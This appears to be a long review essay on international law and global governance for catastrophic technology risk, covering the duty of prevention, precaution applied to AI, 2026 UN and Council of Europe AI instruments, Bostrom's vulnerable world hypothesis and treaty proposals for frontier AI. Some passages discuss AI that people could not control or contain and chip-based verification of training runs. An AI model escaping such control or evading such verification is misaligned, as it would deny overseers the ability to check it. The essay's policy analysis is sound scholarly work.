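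The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the duty to prevent cross-border harm in its 2001 articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The articles cover lawful activities that might cause significant physical harm in another country. Their definition of risk includes a high probability of significant harm, such as from a factory that will almost certainly spoil a neighbouring country's fishery, and a low probability of disastrous harm, such as from a laboratory with a tiny chance of starting a pandemic.

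Before approving such an activity, a state must assess the risk. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response. It must consult them if they ask, but they have no veto. If the talks fail, it may still approve the activity, provided it takes their interests into account.

These articles suit a dam near a border. For a technology that could harm everyone, a state would have to notify every other state. The articles cover only physical harm, so they would exclude an AI system that merely caused a run on foreign banks, though they might include one that disabled foreign power stations. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so they are binding only where they reflect customary international law.

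The duty of prevention requires due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort but does not guarantee the result. If it licenses and inspects its laboratories and punishes carelessness, it may not have breached its duty when an accident happens. The effort required grows with the danger. Sergey Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, wants states to treat due diligence as continuous risk management, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems before release and enforceable safety rules for advanced genetic research. He also thinks some technologies need collective limits that do not depend on each state's consent, which goes beyond the incremental view.

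The International Court of Justice strengthened the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges held unanimously that customary international law requires every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The standard is stringent and includes regulating private companies. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, and a state that breaches it may have to stop the unlawful conduct and pay compensation.

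A lawyer could apply much of this reasoning to dangerous technology, especially the part about private companies. But scientists largely agree about the environmental danger the Court was dealing with, whereas they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction at all.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to overcome that difficulty by arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though no treaty mentions it.

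1. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off preventing it.
2. This precautionary principle applies to dangerous technology in general as well as to the environment.
3. It requires states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
4. Enough experts fear that AI could cause human extinction for it to count as a threat of irreversible damage.
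5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first step comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, and many environmental treaties repeat it. To support the fourth step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that precaution is meant for this sort of disagreement among scientists.

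The second step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, to trade rules on food safety, and to European Union (EU) courts that have applied the precautionary principle to consumer health. They also report contrary rulings. The appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited authoritative formulation. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further and held that states must apply the precautionary approach, but that case concerned marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

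The third step has better support. In 2011 the tribunal's seabed chamber found that due diligence requires a state to act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even where the evidence is insufficient. The European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in 2009 when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously or inform the public about them.

How much a state must do is less clear. Druzin and colleagues want developers to prove their systems safe and would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a 2010 case about a pulp mill. Taken literally, the proposal would forbid almost every current AI model,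 including harmless ones, because nobody fully understands how they work.

Critics object that precaution would sacrifice guaranteed benefits to avoid a speculative harm. The American law professor John McGinnis would wait to regulate the existential risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply supports taking some precautions but does not show which ones, and the Rio Declaration itself calls only for cost-effective measures.

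These objections still allow the more modest conclusion that states probably have to investigate serious warnings about AI, and that they have a respectable legal argument for restricting it before the danger is certain. That argument could be useful in a trade dispute. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority of qualified scientists. A country that refused to import an untested AI system might defend itself in the same way.

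### Whether a duty matters without an enforcer

The most obvious objection to the duty Druzin and colleagues propose is that it would change very little, because governments can ignore a duty that nobody enforces. They foresee this problem, and choose the right to life partly because human rights tribunals already exist and can hear complaints.

Extending existing law has worked in at least one climate case. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, relying partly on the right to life, ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a quarter from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the country narrowly met the target. A court could in principle also order a government to regulate AI laboratories. But the Dutch order came from a national court, and the Dutch government obeys its courts.

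International human rights law is especially hard to enforce against China and the United States, the countries that matter most for advanced AI. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it, but declared that its courts cannot apply it directly, and never joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. Neither country accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance. The right to life may bind both as customary law, as Druzin and colleagues argue, but no court could readily order either country to honour it.

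Even in Europe, borders can obstruct legal claims. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate change complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because they lived outside those countries' jurisdiction. A Kenyan worried about an AI system in California would face a similar obstacle in many courts.

Even a successful case may not stop the activity. In the 2010 pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina properly before authorising construction. The court treated that finding as a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

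A legal duty can still influence a government that never appears in court. Officials cite it when they argue for a bill, and diplomats can negotiate over how to meet it instead of whether it exists. But this influence is slow and works best on governments that already want to comply.

### The international rules on AI in 2026

AI is now the main test of the gradual approach, and states have produced a great deal of guidance but very little binding law. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which are inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work. Participation is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven rich states of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, and about a hundred states belonged to none.

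| Instrument or body | What it does | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Sets out ethical principles | No |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Sets goals for digital policy, including AI | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI (first met in March 2026) | Assesses the evidence | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first held in July 2026) | Gives states a yearly forum | No |
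| Council of Europe convention on AI (open for signature since 2024) | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only those that ratify it, once it is in force |

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and it led to the panel and the dialogue. The compact is cautious. For example, the states committed to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with international law but, as Chesterman points out, only called on technology companies to respect international human rights.

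The General Assembly established the scientific panel in August 2025 with 40 independent experts, who first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They are meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, as climate scientists do for climate negotiators, but they cannot make rules. Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the work can be as non-political as its mandate requires. The panel warns that a few firms hold too much power, but it also wants AI to spread quickly, which he thinks would make poorer countries more dependent on those firms.

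The panel's first findings are awkward for gradualists, because law that improves as knowledge grows depends on that knowledge arriving in time. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In a September brief, the panel added that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national borders (announced in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

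The Council of Europe's convention is the closest AI equivalent to the 1985 ozone convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that its members spent two years drafting the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. They adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed.

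The Council of Europe's AI convention will take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The EU is not a Council member, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than 16 months after it was signed. Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly to signal support.

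Ratifying the AI convention would still leave gaps. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect, although he thinks its flexible principles make it more robust. The convention also excludes national defence. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. Its defenders could answer that the 1985 ozone convention did not restrict any gas either. Once the AI convention is in force, its parties would hold a regular conference, where they could interpret its principles and gradually agree on what they require.

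### Who would extend the law

Maas does not claim that the present patchwork is good enough. In his review, Chesterman presents the book as an argument against the pessimistic belief that AI is too unpredictable or too inevitable to govern. Maas offers tools for choosing among institutions rather than a blueprint. He doubts that states can usefully ban AI techniques, since most have both civilian and military uses, and would focus instead on what systems can do. He thinks bans on particular uses have a better record, and one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support.

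Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, admires the book but thinks it neglects power. He counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" and asks whom it refers to. A few private companies decide which advanced systems to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. States can still restrain them, as American export controls on chips have shown, but may not want to. He also thinks Maas's reluctance to prescribe hides the most urgent gap, the lack of firm international limits on AI that people could not control or contain. Chesterman has suggested an international agency for AI.

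His criticism is persuasive about incentives but less so about private power itself. Chemical companies also knew more about CFCs than diplomats did, and they decided how much to make. Governments could still regulate CFCs once the largest producers had substitutes to sell. Advocates of a stronger institution would also have to answer Chesterman's question, because the same governments and companies would have to accept that institution.

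Maas himself warns that the world may not get many more chances to govern AI well, which is hard to reconcile with a method that relies on repeated correction. Chesterman doubts that states will make major changes without a crisis. They created the League of Nations after one world war and the UN after another. He cites the Montreal Protocol to show that states can sometimes move quickly, but even that agreement came after the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

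## The view that binding institutions must exist before the danger does

Gradual law works if states get enough warning of a danger and have time to correct their mistakes. Bostrom doubts that they can always count on either. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy.

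His main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is hard and costly. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, anyone could have made one. Szilard might have persuaded the American government to ban the research, but physicists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried to confiscate every window and battery, but they would probably have been willing to do so only after bombs had destroyed a few cities.

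### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
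2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many want money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In such a world, an invention could lead to devastation in four ways.

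| Type | Example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | People use a technology in good faith, but it carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet |

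The more harm a single attack does, the less easy attacks need to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

The "safe first strike" is a variation on the Cold War. Each superpower kept missiles on submarines that strategists believed the other could not find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first, for fear that the other was about to.

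Global governance does least against hidden risks, because people who don't see a danger would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly. A world body would help only if it were more cautious or better informed than they were. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, is a near precedent. Scientists expected it to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they got that answer right.

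### The two governance gaps

Bostrom considers other remedies before turning to government. Stopping all invention would sacrifice so much that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can delay the danger, but this is not a lasting solution if destruction stays easier than defence.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction also helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, or one in every million people. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, so suppose the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the 8,000 would then prevent devastation only if it takes between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, so it would remove about 8 per cent of the risk (log 2 ÷ log 8,000).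 Bostrom's rough estimate is 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves two gaps in governance. The first is within states, where police cannot stop every individual or small group from doing something catastrophic. To show what closing this gap might take, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The second gap is between states, where nobody can reliably stop a government from doing, or permitting, something catastrophic.

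Closing only one gap would leave some dangers in place. A government with perfect control over its citizens could still launch a first strike. A world body that kept the peace between governments could not stop a lone attacker in a country whose police were not looking for one. Bostrom argues that closing both gaps would protect the world against most vulnerabilities and let people keep inventing safely.

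### When one state without safeguards is too many

Greenhouse gases take time to build up, and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so Bostrom thinks the world can tolerate a few who escape punishment. Even if global warming were much worse, the world could survive some cheating as long as enough states cut their emissions.

Bostrom contrasts this with a technology that would let one person start a pandemic that kills billions. It would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent such an attack. An otherwise admirable democracy might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would put the rest of the world in far greater danger.

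The 8,000 would-be attackers show how much more reliable the safeguards would have to be. If each of them tried once to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would be lost, a disaster that civilisation might survive. If each tried to start the pandemic instead, 80 attempts would still succeed, and one is enough. To keep the chance of any success down to 1 per cent, police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000, a far lower rate than any force achieves against ordinary crime.

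### Why waiting for a visible danger may fail

Bostrom uses the Cold War to answer any government that accepts all this but still prefers to act only when a specific danger appears. States faced a visible danger for decades, he argues, and did not remove it. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident or in a crisis, and they could have reduced the risk by scrapping most of their weapons. Instead their arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. The world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, and long negotiations produced only limited disarmament.

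Cooperation is slow even among willing states. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up the institutions. By the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. But the time between a danger becoming obvious and safeguards being needed could be very short. Bostrom notes that it could even be negative, for instance if scientists could not explain the danger publicly without teaching people how to cause it. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how to turn it into a weapon, governments might have only hours or days to respond.

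He therefore suggests that states could build some capacities in advance and leave them mostly unused. He admits that a surveillance system on standby would make oppression easier, and proposes designs that require several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might be less dangerous than one rushed through by frightened governments in a crisis.

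Bostrom acknowledges a counterexample to his pessimism, the Montreal Protocol, in a note that also mentions the slow progress on climate change. The protocol shows that states sometimes act in time, but they would have to do so every time with a technology that could end civilisation in a single event.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger governance, and he thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

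He mentions some of the arguments against strong global governance only briefly, does not try to weigh them against the arguments in favour, and does not conclude that it would be best on balance. His argument is only for the power to prevent great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of a few dangerous technologies, not for a government over ordinary matters.

Bostrom's practical suggestions are modest. States could require background checks in certain laboratories, track important equipment and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Gradualists could support all of these measures, but Bostrom differs from them in warning that the measures would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

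### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the evidence for a growing danger is weak. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observed that many people in the technology industry believe small groups can do ever more damage with bombs, germs, aircraft and computers, but he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal, and he saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

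Kelly's claim depends on what "working alone" means. A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner needs no accomplice, but thousands of people built the aircraft. A vulnerable world might arise similarly if specialists did the difficult work and sold the results cheaply. Wilson reported around 2012 that amateurs could already order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars. But this shows only that tools had become cheaper, and Hanson was asking for evidence about harm.

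A better reply is that the hypothesis does not depend on a trend, because one invention would be enough and past records might give no hint of it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy did know explosives, but his experience misled him because the bomb relied on physics that was only a few decades old.

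Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole planet on fire. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants could learn nothing about the danger from their long record of safety, and learning more science would give them the ability to start the fire.

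If a clean record does not count against the hypothesis, as this reply holds, it is hard to see what would. Nielsen agrees that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make them cautious, because people probably did not suspect such things were possible until they met them. These examples show that nature contains dangerous surprises, but not that any surprise is both easy to produce and ruinous, and humanity has so far survived all three. The hypothesis therefore deserves some probability, but nobody has a good way to estimate it, and the strength of Bostrom's case for global governance depends on how high it is.

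Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad law. People can imagine unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent and others that it would cause, and he saw no easy way to weigh them against each other. He thought Bostrom should have looked for new disadvantages of governance as well as new advantages. One reply is to limit the rules to a few catastrophic abilities, so that a bad rule would do less damage and leave ordinary law unchanged. However, the institution enforcing the rules could still be dangerous.

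Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is reluctant to accept the remedy. He suspects there are alternatives, and asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He has not worked out how to design such a system.

### Wilson's treaty

Wilson wants every state to join a single treaty, because dangerous work can move to wherever the law is weakest. He gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. States may also hesitate to regulate an industry if they expect to lose it to a country with looser rules.

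The treaty would give a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and public representatives powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every party would have to restrict it, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before continuing. This goes further than the precautionary wording of the UN climate convention, which does not oblige states to act. If nobody could estimate a risk, the experts could still demand cheap protection against the worst case, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

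Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would have to register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to international inspectors. Wilson also suggests licensing the machines that make DNA and fitting them with electronic locators. States would have to limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what their regulators could oversee.

Under Wilson's scheme, a laboratory that broke the safety rules would pay a substantial fine, and a government that failed to regulate its laboratories would be liable for any significant damage. He proposes either special national courts or an international court, which could hear complaints from citizens and order dangerous work to stop. Violators could face penalties even if they had caused no harm. This is the most useful part of the scheme, because nobody could pay the damages after a large enough catastrophe.

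Wilson would also let a majority, or two-thirds, of the parties change the treaty for all of them, for instance by adding a new technology. He models this on the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, but that procedure applies only to gases already on the list. His version would bring the treaty close to a supranational institution, since it could bind states to rules they had voted against. Some states might stay out for that reason, and the treaty could not bind them, so making it stronger also makes it more likely to leave the gap Wilson set out to close.

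### Chesterman's agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a compromise reached after a stronger proposal failed. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation that would control every aspect of atomic power, from raw materials to power stations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower instead suggested giving countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build bombs. The IAEA began work four years later and now checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them.

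In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes a similar bargain for AI. Less advanced states would gain access to useful technology, and the leading states would get some assurance that dangerous systems would not spread. He considers comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable, so the agency he proposes would concentrate on a few "red lines". States would have to give up lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that people might be unable to control or contain. They would also have to ensure that anyone could trace an AI system to a person or company responsible for it.

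The agency would bind its member states, which would pass laws to bind companies. It would set safety standards, collect information about rogue systems and help trace their makers, although Chesterman concedes this might be impossible. States would periodically review progress towards general AI and decide whether research needed further limits. He rejects a worldwide register of AI systems because it might have to include every computer program. Systems could carry a digital signature instead.

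Enforcement would be gradual. States would have to notify the agency of emergencies that threatened other countries, a duty like the one they accepted for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. In a grave enough case, the Security Council could impose sanctions or authorise force. But the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could not act against either country without that country's consent.

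The IAEA's history is a similar warning. The agency was built to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and Chesterman notes that the agency's official history calls it "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. An AI agency on the same model might keep dangerous systems away from smaller states while the leading powers kept competing to build them. Chesterman also notes that stricter international laws attract fewer states, which is the gradualists' main argument. In 2021 he saw no immediate danger of uncontrollable AI, but in his 2026 review of Maas's book he considered the lack of firm limits on such systems the most urgent gap in the law.

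### Binding limits on the most advanced AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators supervise the largest AI training runs and that an international agency certify those regulators. States without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips, a penalty that does not depend on the Security Council.

The rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, initially 10^26 arithmetic operations. That would cover about five to ten of the world's largest companies. Developers would have to notify their government before training such a model, and might later need its approval. Auditors could check data centres by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Regulators could stop that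 run, and a company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control for their possible military use each have at least six manufacturers. He acknowledges that his plan would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed large concentrations of chips, for example because of better algorithms or training spread across many sites.

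In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states agree to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can continue without catastrophic risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the agreement, people could still use current, safe AI. The parties would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and verify how they are used. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

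The parties could respond to cheating by cutting off the offender's supply of new chips, but the chips it already had would keep working. Research would be harder to police than chips, since a few people can have an important idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Both proposals are narrow in scope but intrusive within it, and they differ on how to establish the institutions. Belfield expects his to take years or decades to build, through incremental steps that each create pressure for the next. A gradualist could agree with most of that. The remaining dispute is whether there will be enough time before the danger arrives.

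### From "one failure is too many" to a strong global body

Suppose that a single failure really would be too many. It follows that the world needs a strong global body only if six further premises are true:

1. The dangerous ability will spread to enough states or people to make at least one failure likely.
2. No simpler measure, such as better defences or control over a few suppliers, would be enough.
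3. States that act only by consent will not get every capable state to take the necessary precautions.
4. States could not create the body quickly enough once the danger became clear.
5. The body would reduce the danger to an acceptable level.
6. It would not create a danger as bad as the one it removed.

The need to prevent every failure is a reason to cover every state that could cause one, but there may be far fewer of those than there are states. If two countries controlled a technology, an agreement between them could be enough, as long as nobody else could obtain it. The countries that make the chips for advanced AI might do much to keep others from obtaining it by choosing whom to sell to. Bostrom himself accepts that one dominant power could in theory prevent every failure alone.

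The case for a universal body becomes stronger as a technology spreads, but the body must also become more intrusive. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, inspectors could visit every registered laboratory and still miss the danger, so they would have to watch people's homes. The treaties that Wilson, Chesterman and Belfield propose therefore suit technologies that many countries could use but that still require visible laboratories or data centres. These treaties would do little in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where his argument for strong control is most compelling.

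A global body could also greatly reduce the risk and still fail. In the earlier example of 195 states, inspectors who made every state ten times safer would lower the yearly worldwide risk from 86 per cent to 18 per cent (1 − 0.999^195), which is still high. Advocates of a strong body therefore have to show that it would be extraordinarily reliable, as well as better than what exists now.

Bostrom uses the Cold War to show that states may cooperate too slowly even when they can see a danger, which makes early institutions look necessary. But the same history also makes them look improbable, because governments that kept thousands of warheads through decades of acknowledged risk seem unlikely to admit inspectors over a technology that nobody has invented. Early institutions may still be necessary, and Chesterman's bargain and Belfield's chip controls at least give states a reason to join before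 a disaster.

Bostrom says least about the premise that a global body would not create a comparable danger. He mentions that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, but leaves others to judge how much weight this risk deserves.

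## The view that a global authority would create its own irreversible failure

Some writers think the danger of somebody capturing a world government is reason enough not to build one. In their view, humanity can survive a bad government because there are others, and uniting under a single government to prevent one catastrophe would expose humanity to another.

Even a well-meaning world authority would sometimes choose the wrong rules, because nobody knows for certain which technologies are dangerous. The people who made those rules might be the only ones able to correct them.

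### Six arguments for divided power

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the American law professor Craig Lerner (2018) gives six arguments against using global governance to address existential threats. The title refers to the Genesis story in which the survivors of the Flood build a tower towards heaven and God stops them by dividing their language. Lerner thinks this division may have been good for them.

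He complains that the usual case for global governance rests on "little more than linguistic parallelism". People call a threat global because of where the harm would fall, and then assume that the response must be global too. But an asteroid could kill people everywhere, and NASA, which answers to the United States Congress, has done most of the work of finding dangerous ones.

Lerner's six arguments are that global governance is infeasible, encourages groupthink, and gives up the benefits of decentralisation, redundancy, accountability and competition.

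A global authority may be infeasible because states have different stakes in the same threat. Moderate warming might improve harvests in Russia and Canada, and Lerner doubts that people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where the average January temperature is −38°C, want to pay taxes to prevent it. Some states also expect large military or commercial gains from AI and nanotechnology, so they are unlikely to give up control of either. These differing interests make agreement hard to reach, but they are also why advocates want binding rules, since a state that gains from a risky technology may neglect the safety of everyone else.

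**Groupthink** is the tendency of people in one institution to converge on one view. Analysts are rewarded for telling their superiors what they want to hear, and dissenters have often left by the time they are proved right. A single body might also fix on one threat and neglect the rest. Lerner's examples include Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 attack and the United States' failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both were failures of national governments, so dividing power does not prevent groupthink, though it makes disagreement elsewhere more likely.

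Lerner defends decentralisation by extending Brandeis's argument about state laboratories to the whole world. If countries respond to a threat in different ways, everyone gets more evidence about what works. He concedes that in an apocalyptic health crisis a decisive cure would most likely come through central planning. Brandeis's condition that an experiment not put the rest of the country at risk also applies between countries, since they learn little from another country's experiment if its failure kills their people too.

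Redundancy allows one system to fail safely only if its backups are independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had several seals on its booster rockets, but freezing weather affected them all in the same way. Lerner expects separate groups with different cultures to make more independent attempts at a solution than one global body would. That helps when one success is enough, as with a vaccine, but each extra laboratory handling a lethal virus is another place from which it could escape.

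Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who would vote for a global one or how anyone would count the votes. Its officials could claim to speak for a majority that nobody had measured, and they might override dissenters because they were confident they were saving humanity. Lerner includes global tyranny among the catastrophic risks to weigh, but warns against overstating it.

He also thinks accountable governments act faster, and cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project was fast, but it created one of the dangers that global governance is meant to control. National accountability also doesn't help foreigners, since Kenyans, for example, cannot vote out an American government that regulates its laboratories badly.

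Rivalry between nations drives discovery. When President Kennedy promised a Moon landing in 1962, he told Americans that their country intended to be first. But rivals in a race may also cut corners on safety. For AI, Lerner suggests that scientists adopt voluntary guidelines, as biologists did at Asilomar in California in 1975, but earlier in the article he doubts that scientists would give up rewarding experiments that no government forbids.

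His arguments are strongest when people are looking for a solution, and weaker when someone must be stopped from creating the danger. His claim that a worldwide institution could never act decisively is also in some tension with his fear that it might become a tyranny. Both could be true, since officials too slow to deflect an asteroid might still be able to imprison their critics.

### A global regulator for AI

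Adam Thierer (2023) of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes a similar case about AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He wrote it a few months after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. He calls proposals for a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work".

Thierer thinks a global regulator is unlikely to work because states break or refuse the treaties they already have. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. More than 30 states, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines. He expects inspectors to have even more trouble controlling software than physical weapons.

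He thinks it unwise mainly because of the surveillance it would need. The same research can produce a medical robot or a weapon, so inspectors would have to watch all of it. Researchers who feared losing trade secrets might then abandon useful projects. A government able to monitor every laboratory and computer could also control what people say and where they go.

Thierer uses the term "risk substitution" for replacing one bad outcome with another that falls on the same people. For example, a country that stopped developing military AI might be safer from its own accidents but defenceless against a rival that cheated. He prefers voluntary standards, constant communication between governments and narrow export controls, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary regulation.

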